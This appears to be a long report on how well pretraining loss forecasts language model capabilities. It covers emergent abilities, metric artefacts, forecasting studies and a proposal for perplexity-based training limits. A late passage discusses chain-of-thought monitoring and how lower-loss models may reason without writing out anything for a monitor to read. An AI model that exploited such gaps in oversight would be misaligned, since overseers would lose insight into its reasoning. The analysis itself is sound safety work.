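A gap of 0.1 nats therefore allows such an event to take up as much as 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, of the model's output. A model reaches this limit if it matches real text 90.5% of the time and otherwise produces something that never occurs in real text. The gap is this small because researchers calculate the loss only on real text. Probability that the model gives to anything else raises the loss only by lowering the probability of the real continuations.

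Things that are common in real text can also almost vanish from the output. With the same gap of 0.1 nats, an event that makes up 1% of real text could fall to about one in 6 million. But Pinsker's inequality limits the absolute difference between any event's probabilities under P and Q to √(D/2), which is about 22 percentage points for a gap of 0.1 nats. For gaps above 1.594 nats, *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a tighter limit, √(1 − e^(−D)).

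These limits are far too loose for rare harms. The gap would have to be about a millionth of a nat to guarantee that an event absent from real text makes up no more than one output in a million. Retraining the small model of Ajroldi and colleagues changed its loss by about 2,700 times that amount.

The limit also weakens as an answer gets longer, because the gaps for each token add up. The 9.5% figure applies to a single token that follows real text. For whole answers, an average gap of 0.1 nats per token gives the following limits:

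| Length of the answer | Gap for the whole answer | Largest possible share of answers of a kind absent from real text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.1 nats | 9.5% |
| 10 tokens | 1 nat | 63% |
| 100 tokens | 10 nats | 99.995% |

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed this growth in models they trained on a reasoning task. By the end of training, the gap for a whole answer was proportional to its length. They also measured how often a model assigned a real answer less than 1/N of its probability in the data. This frequency sometimes rose during training while the gap kept falling, so a model can get better on average while getting worse at producing certain good answers.

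A tenth is the upper limit on how much of a model's output could be things absent from real text, and nothing here suggests that ordinary models reach it. The evidence that they do not comes from examining their output, which is a separate measurement from the loss.

### The unknown floor

Even these loose limits require a value for D, which nobody knows. Researchers can measure L, but to find D they would have to subtract the entropy of real text. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that D cannot be estimated in general, because it depends on the true distribution of the data. The measured loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. For example, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) obtained a figure of 2.56 nats per token from a language model, but the true entropy of the texts it studied may be lower.

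Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, looked for the point at which more context stops improving predictions. Claude Shannon had estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text, and he thought the benefit of context levelled off after about 100 characters. Using language models instead of people, Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss per character on a large collection of web pages was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though the loss on poems did seem to reach one. If the decline continued indefinitely, the entropy per character of the web text could be far below any loss yet measured.

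The fitted floor E leaves the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss uncertain, because E depends on the formula used to fit it. Ajroldi and colleagues obtained two floors from the same runs. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, these would put the gap at 0.58 or 0.97 nats. An event absent from real text could then make up as much as 44% or 62% of the model's next-token predictions.

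### Errors and damage

Suppose a held-out leaflet gives the dose of a medicine as 10 milligrams, and the model assigns that number a probability of 1%. Its loss on that token is 4.6 nats, the same as for an adjective in a hotel review that was assigned the same probability. The average loss doesn't include the harm a mistake would cause, which would correspond to the cost of an insurance claim. Michaud and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, or 3.5 to 7 nats. These are the hardest tokens to predict, but not necessarily the ones where a mistake would hurt somebody.

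Accurate predictions can also be harmful. If the held-out text includes working instructions for making a poison, predicting them well lowers the model's loss. A fall in loss may therefore mean fewer dangerous mistakes, more dangerous knowledge, or both. Post-training can change how often the model reveals that knowledge.

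## How well loss predicts particular capabilities

Models could learn capabilities in many different orders and still have the same loss curve, but real training may follow only a few of those orders. If so, loss could be a good guide to capabilities in practice, even though it does not determine them. Researchers have tested this by giving the same tasks to many models and comparing the scores with model size, computing power or loss.

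### Early reports of sudden abilities

The standard example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the problem barely rose as the models grew about a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

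Jason Wei and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recognise such an ability on a graph when scores stay at chance up to a certain scale and then rise well above chance.

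In one of two experiments on harmful behaviour, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use, was right 66% of the time. COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. In the language models, this ratio rose smoothly with size above about 12 billion parameters. For the largest model it was 1.5 when the descriptions left out race and 2.21 when they included it. Ganguli and colleagues think that nobody should use language models for this purpose. They chose the task to show that a harmful ability can appear without anyone intending it.

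The other experiment produced the smooth rise in toxicity, and Ganguli and colleagues note much the same trend in a separate study of Gopher. A developer who had measured toxicity in a few small models could therefore have made a reasonable forecast for a larger one. Toxicity rose while the loss fell, so the loss curve alone would not have shown even the direction of the change.

### How a metric can create a jump

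*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then p^n. For ten tokens, steady improvement in p gives the following scores.

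| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens expected in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. If L is the loss on each token of the answer, then p is e^(−L) and the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−nL). A smooth fall in L can therefore produce a sudden rise in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

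A similar effect occurs when a test has a pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that grows in proportion to the logarithm of model size. If the test only records whether this score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size.

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four versions of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they required every digit to be correct, performance on the longer answers rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also asked many more questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance at getting every digit right.

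That second result is an example of the rule of three. A model that gets half its tokens right will correctly answer about one in a thousand ten-token questions. It would most likely score zero on a 200-question test, and an observer might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed there appeared under one of two metrics. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. To create a jump on purpose, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when measured by the number of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off.

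### What the metric argument leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can never have them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that even this claim goes too far. It lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, with jumps that it says the choice of metric does not explain. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence on BIG-Bench. The score divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step from one model to the next. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range would be 85 points and the typical step 10, giving an emergence score of 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

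*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives experimental evidence of jumps that do not come from a threshold. It compared models that learned addition from different random starting points and tested them on numbers of a different length from those in training. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. An average over many such runs could change smoothly with scale yet describe hardly any individual model, which matters to a developer who can afford only one run at the largest size.

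*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether a jump persists under other metrics, in other parts of the test and with other prompts, and whether a change inside the model accounts for it. But a jump that disappears under another metric can still matter to users. A teacher might give partial credit for getting nine out of ten digits right, but a bank would not. A computer program with one wrong token often fails to run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want from the model.

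Their argument does suggest forecasting by extrapolating the smooth quantity and then converting it into the score people care about. But the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to get 98% of tokens right and it gets 99%. The difference in loss is about 0.01 nats per token, which would be a good result for a forecast of average loss. For a ten-token answer, the forecast score is 82% and the actual score is 90%. For a 100-token answer, they are 13% and 37%.

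The method also needs a smooth quantity specific to the task. The L in the formula is the loss on the answers to this task, whereas a scaling law forecasts the average loss over all kinds of text.

### Wrong answers count too

For multiple-choice tests, even the loss on the right answer is not enough. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from the model's probabilities to its score:

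1. The model assigns a probability to the text of each option.
2. The examiner ignores all other text and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to one.
3. The model gets the mark if the right option has the highest probability.

They give the example of a question with four options, where the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model gets the question right. If the 0.6 all goes to one wrong option, the model chooses that option instead. The model would score 100% on a test made up of the first kind of question and zero on a test made up of the second, even though its loss on the right answers would be 0.92 nats in both cases.

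Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the computing power used to train a model and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. After the examiner's rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

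The team also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Switching to this continuous measure had removed some of the jumps in the 2023 paper. But a smooth curve can still be hard to forecast, and in the 2024 experiments the Brier score did little to make results more predictable, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

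Pooling many cases solves the problem for independent fires, but not for benchmark questions. A forecaster who knows the wrong options' average probability still cannot tell on how many questions one of them is more probable than the right one. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as computing power increased, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve to each wrong option of each question, but leave open whether such curves would extrapolate well.

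### A forecast made in advance

All the evidence so far comes from models that researchers had already tested, but OpenAI made a forecast beforehand. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished and used only information available before training began. It extrapolated from smaller models, each trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

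A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law in computing power C:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose a model with 1/10,000 of the target model's computing power has an average of 4 on the left-hand side, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 2%. A model with ten times as much computing power has an average of 3, or about 5%. Each tenfold increase in computing power then multiplies the average by 0.75. After three more increases the average is 1.27, so the forecast for the target model is a typical pass rate of 28%.

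OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Its forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This is the best evidence that a developer can forecast a named capability far in advance, but it has little to do with average loss. OpenAI measured how smaller models' pass rates changed with computing power and extrapolated to a larger model on the same kind of problem, much as an insurer forecasts fires from records of past fires. The method works only if the smaller models sometimes succeed. OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs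 about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

OpenAI also said that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models had got worse as they grew, so anyone extrapolating from them would have forecast a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts work. It fitted a curve relating computing power to pass rates on models that used less computing power, then used the curve to predict the pass rate of the model that used the most. It repeated this with different limits on the computing power of the models in the fit. On its benchmark, the forecasts were useful if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's computing power. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the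 fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's forecast covered three orders of magnitude, so the range must depend on the task and on how consistently the developer trains its models.

### Scores plotted against loss

Other researchers have used the loss itself as the measure of progress. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They saved copies of the models during training and tested them on twelve tasks in English and Chinese. When they plotted score against loss, all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for longer did about as well as a large model with the same loss. The result also held for 28 smaller models that they trained separately, and for nearly all the published results of Meta's LLaMA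 models.

On eight tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. For TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss brought a higher score. The other four tasks were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. Performance on the two exams still began to improve at about the same loss when Du and colleagues measured it with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score.

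They therefore proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, loss closely tracks the abilities models already have but can still be a poor predictor of new ones. The 28 smaller models all scored near chance on the four difficult tasks. From those scores alone, a researcher could not have known that improvement would start at a loss of 2.2, or that it would start at all. That value also applies only to one mixture of English and Chinese text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a general threshold.

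Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what has to stay the same for equal loss to mean equal performance. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models and changed one part of the training at a time. Their measure of performance was the model's loss on the right answer to each question. They related it to the loss on general text by the formula

L_task = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

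The two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved this curve substantially. Model size, the length of text the model could process and the settings of the training algorithm had little or no effect, and even replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different design, moved the curve only slightly.

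So if two models learn from the same data and reach the same loss, their losses on the tasks should be similar. But the loss on right answers doesn't measure how often a model chooses them. The formula described Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge well, even though the model never did better than guessing there. The probability it gave the right answers rose, but not enough relative to the wrong ones to beat chance.

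Lourie and colleagues build on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments*, their 2026 paper on tuning. They compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they place normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. On several easy tasks, including a simpler set of school science questions, accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both versions. They conclude that a researcher who holds the data fixed and only wants a better model can rely on loss, because the version that reaches a given loss with less compute will also gain the corresponding abilities with less compute.

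That conclusion can be reached without knowing what those abilities will be. It implies that two models with the same data and a loss of 1.8 should be about equally capable, but if no model has yet reached 1.8, it doesn't show what such a model could do. Forecasting that requires extrapolating the curve that links loss to performance on the task, which works only if the curve has a regular shape.

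### How often the curve is regular

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, estimated how common regular curves are. They reanalysed data from Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. All the tasks and collections were well known. A task counted as predictable if its score closely followed a curve of the form

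score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss on held-out text. This makes the score a straight line when one plots it against e^(cL), and a forecaster can extend a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the other 28 into five types:

- inverse, where scores get worse as the loss improves;
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction;
- noisy, where scores improve but with a lot of scatter;
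- trendless, where loss and score have no clear relation;
- breakthrough, where scores are flat at first and then rise along an S-shaped curve.

The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so other researchers might classify some tasks differently. The 39% could understate how predictable capabilities are, since a breakthrough task does have a systematic relation to loss, even though one can't see from the flat part of the curve where the rise will begin. It could also be too high, because closely fitting scores that researchers already have is easier than forecasting correctly. The figure also describes only one collection of tasks and models. A new capability may have little in common with those 46 tasks, so using 39% as the probability that it will be predictable would raise the reference class problem again.

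Lourie, Hu and Cho then showed how sensitive the curves are to choices that seem minor, such as which held-out text researchers use to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. HellaSwag is a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a story, and CoQA asks questions in the form of a conversation.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on computer code |
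|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two collections give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns showed the same models and scores, and only the loss on the horizontal axis differed. For CoQA, this difference reversed which training data seemed to produce more ability at a given loss.

They also compared Gadre's results with those of a second group, led by Ian Magnusson, on ten tasks that both had used. The two groups had trained models on some of the same collections, but their model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options differed. Three of the ten tasks showed clearly different patterns between the two groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set of results and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's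 models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise prove regular with more or better data.

The marking can also be wrong. Lourie, Hu and Cho left another task, SIQA, out of their analysis because the testing software had contained incorrect answers. They describe their findings as a judgement on current practice and think better methods of measurement may remove some of the irregularity.

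### Learning the shape from other training runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), by a team that includes all three of these researchers, uses a small neural network instead of a single formula. The network learned from 144 language-model training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first fifth of training and the losses on 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of training.

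The network's predictions were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between average loss and score, was wrong by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss instead of a forecast. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as the ranges meant to contain 80% of later scores contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score on a task 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the usual method.

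To find out where the improvement came from, the team trained two other versions of the network, one with only past scores as input and the other with past scores and the average loss.

| Information the network received | Average error on ARC-Easy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Past scores only | 2.2 |
| Past scores and average loss | 3.6 |
| Past scores and losses on individual tokens | 1.9 |

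ARC-Easy is the simpler set of science questions. Across all the tests, past scores and the more flexible method accounted for about 90% of the improvement, and losses on individual tokens accounted for the other 10%. Once the network was given past scores, adding the average loss did not improve its predictions. A task's past scores were therefore the best predictor of its future scores, as one would expect from credibility theory when there are many past scores and tasks differ widely.

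The network also predicted scores on 13 tasks that the team had kept out of its training, with no loss of accuracy, though it still had the early scores on those tasks for each run it was predicting. The average error was about half a point on HellaSwag but more than five points on BoolQ. The method has so far covered only multiple-choice tests, and the team notes that tasks requiring longer written answers may behave differently.

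### Abilities without a test

The successful forecasts in these studies all concern tasks that someone had already written down and that smaller models, or earlier versions of the same model, could sometimes do. For such tasks, developers can often make useful forecasts across one or two orders of magnitude of computing power, and occasionally more.

Forecasts are much weaker when a test exists but every available model scores at chance. Asking more questions, or measuring the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, may reveal progress that doesn't show in the score. Mamba's results on ARC Challenge show that such progress can continue for a long time while the score stays at chance, so the forecaster would still have to guess when the score will start to rise.

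There are no scores to extrapolate for an ability that nobody has thought to test. This was true of predicting reoffending until Ganguli and colleagues tested a range of existing models on a public set of court records. They could then plot accuracy and racial bias against model size. The bias curve was smooth above a certain size, so a developer could have extended it to larger models. Before the experiment, a developer would have had the loss curve but no reason to look for the bias.

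An insurer faces the same limit with a peril it has never defined, because it cannot count claims for something no policy describes. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before training large models. Such a register can show whether a company's forecasts are accurate, but someone has to choose which capabilities to include. Ganguli and colleagues believe that a model's developers and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities even after training.

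## Why models with the same loss differ in capability

The studies that found a close match between test scores and loss compared models during or at the end of pretraining. The loss describes the base model, which is the model at the end of pretraining, but most people use models that have also been post-trained. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published loss records for their own models, and readers could compare these with what the finished models could do.

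### The case for loss as a general measure

Pachocki's argument starts from compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because a token it gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. The average number of bits per token is the cross-entropy loss expressed in bits. Pachocki thinks most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a better compressor, so he regards progress on compression as the key to understanding progress in AI.

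Loss also has an advantage over ordinary tests, which stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019. The published record starts with GPT-3.5, at about 0.99 nats per token on the company's held-out code, and shows the loss at which capabilities appeared. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, a drop in perplexity from GPT-3.5's 2.7 to 2.1.

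*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when the loss is between about 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He says he does not know what these capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

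Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), helps to explain why he ties monitoring to loss. To monitor its models, OpenAI relies heavily on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. The essay reports that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without writing out any reasoning. A model with a lower loss may therefore be able to do more without producing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

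Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names:

- It is hard to compare the losses of different companies.
- A given loss does not correspond to a test result on which anyone could act.
- The loss leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

The first weakness arises partly because loss is measured per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 900 nats. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any fixed limit than they were. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion if both companies used the same test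 text, but at present each tests on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared test.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan's reply of 4 December is mainly about the third weakness. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures.

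| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 nats in loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so they also use more computing power on each question.

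GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with ranking models by loss, because it has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A forecaster who drew a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have expected o3 to score just under 128.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The three-point difference between the first two could be measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on a public index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Error of that size could not account for the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3.

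These results do not contradict the finding that base models trained on the same data to the same loss perform about equally. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model access it. If a base model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of fifty, reinforcement learning might raise that to nine out of ten by rewarding the successful attempts. The developer would still report the same loss, because that loss is measured on the base model.

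An insurer would have similar trouble if it rated houses by an inspection done when they were built. Suppose inspection scores have predicted fires well, and the company expects 100 fires a year among its 100,000 houses. Then 30,000 owners install wood stoves that triple their risk. The company should now expect 70 fires in the unaltered houses and 90 in the others. The total of 160 is six standard deviations above the old forecast, although no inspection score has changed. Insuring more houses of the same kind would not correct the error. The company needs to inspect the houses again or look at recent claims.

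### How much of the progress loss leaves out

Kaplan's examples show that the omission can be large, but four OpenAI models and three Claude models cannot show how large it usually is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusted for differences in how they divide text into tokens, and fitted the formula

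score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

where the score is the finished model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The constant c, the yearly improvement at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Models with the same loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the leading ones (interval 35% to 75%).

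Both sides can use this result. Pachocki can point out that the formula accounts for 90% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.90), and that the estimate implies holding the loss fixed would remove about half of the yearly progress. Kaplan can reply that the other half would continue. Ivanov draws both conclusions, and says that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carried over to the leading companies.

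The 90% is for the loss and the release date combined, and it describes how well the formula fits existing models, not how well it forecasts new ones. The release date stands in for everything else that changed during those 18 months, including better post-training and longer reasoning, and the formula cannot separate their effects. When Ivanov tried more drastic changes, such as using only one company's models, the estimate moved more, but 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

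Ivanov also doubts that the result would hold under an actual cap. Companies that could no longer lower their loss would have a strong reason to move people and computing power into post-training, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. Policyholders also adapt to rules. If an insurer gave discounts for high inspection scores, it would soon be insuring houses built to pass the inspection.

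### Loss and capability changed pace at different times

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to more reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and models that write out their reasoning, all of which arrived within months of one another. Yet the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in those years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although almost three years separate them.

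One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a test made up of unusual programming tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, post-training raises some abilities much more than others, and an average score, like an average loss, does not show this.

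In February 2026, OpenAI's losses showed a sevenfold acceleration, according to Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But two indices of capability, Epoch AI's and one called MCI, showed no matching break in trend. Cotra and Denain's fit left out a further internal model that OpenAI had plotted.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December. METR suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. The loss measures predictions made without any such working, while capability scores usually include its benefits. A new model could therefore have a lower loss without a matching rise in capability scores if it gained less from working at length. The hypothesis appears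 in a research note that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### Why the loss fell faster

The forum writer gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), attributes the break to OpenAI failing to scale up its pretraining for two years and then catching up. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company would also have had computing power in reserve for several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

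The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may result from how progress was measured. Developers now train their models on more code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general progress. OpenAI also concedes that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's suggestion, doubts it but does not rule it out.

Ivanov's data count somewhat against it. He measured losses on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, and his result hardly depended on which he used, though this does not settle the matter for OpenAI's models or its private code. The small sample is less of a problem because every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file would raise all their losses together. A gradual shift towards code in the training data would still affect the comparison between models.

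The new token vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o may also distort the chart. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But this change came in 2024, so it alone cannot have caused a break in 2026.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the loss started at 0.76 and fell at the faster rate of 0.156 nats a year, it would reach about 0.45 in two years. If OpenAI was only catching up and the old rate returned, it would be about 0.72, still above the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made a similar point about an earlier acceleration in the length of tasks that models can complete. According to the comment, if reinforcement learning was merely catching up with pretraining in scale, the long-term trend would move forward by less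 than a year and then continue as before.

### Dates and computing power

A scaling law would help to choose between these explanations, but it needs the computing power behind each model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart drawn again with computing power in place of dates. To see what difference this could make, suppose that the loss follows a fixed curve,

L = 0.5 + 0.4 × C^(−0.1)

where C is computing power as a multiple of what the first model used. These constants are invented. At first the loss is 0.90. If C grows by 70% in a year, the loss falls by 0.021. If C instead grows a hundredfold in a year, the loss falls by 0.148, about seven times as much. On a chart with dates along the bottom, the second year would look like a revolution. On a chart with computing power along the bottom, both years would lie on the same curve.

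This does not show that OpenAI's computing power grew a hundredfold. Better training methods can have the same effect as more computing power, and a curve fitted to the old methods would then be wrong too. Companies publish very little that would help distinguish the two explanations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, but an upper limit for most of a company's models is not enough to fit a curve.

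Without such figures, outsiders can extrapolate only by date. A straight line fitted to OpenAI's losses from 2022 to 2025 would have missed most of the drop in 2026.

### Using loss as a limit

Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit concern what companies would do once a limit existed. The first is that loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025) had raised a similar problem with laws on advanced AI in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Those laws were largely based on the assumption that models would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

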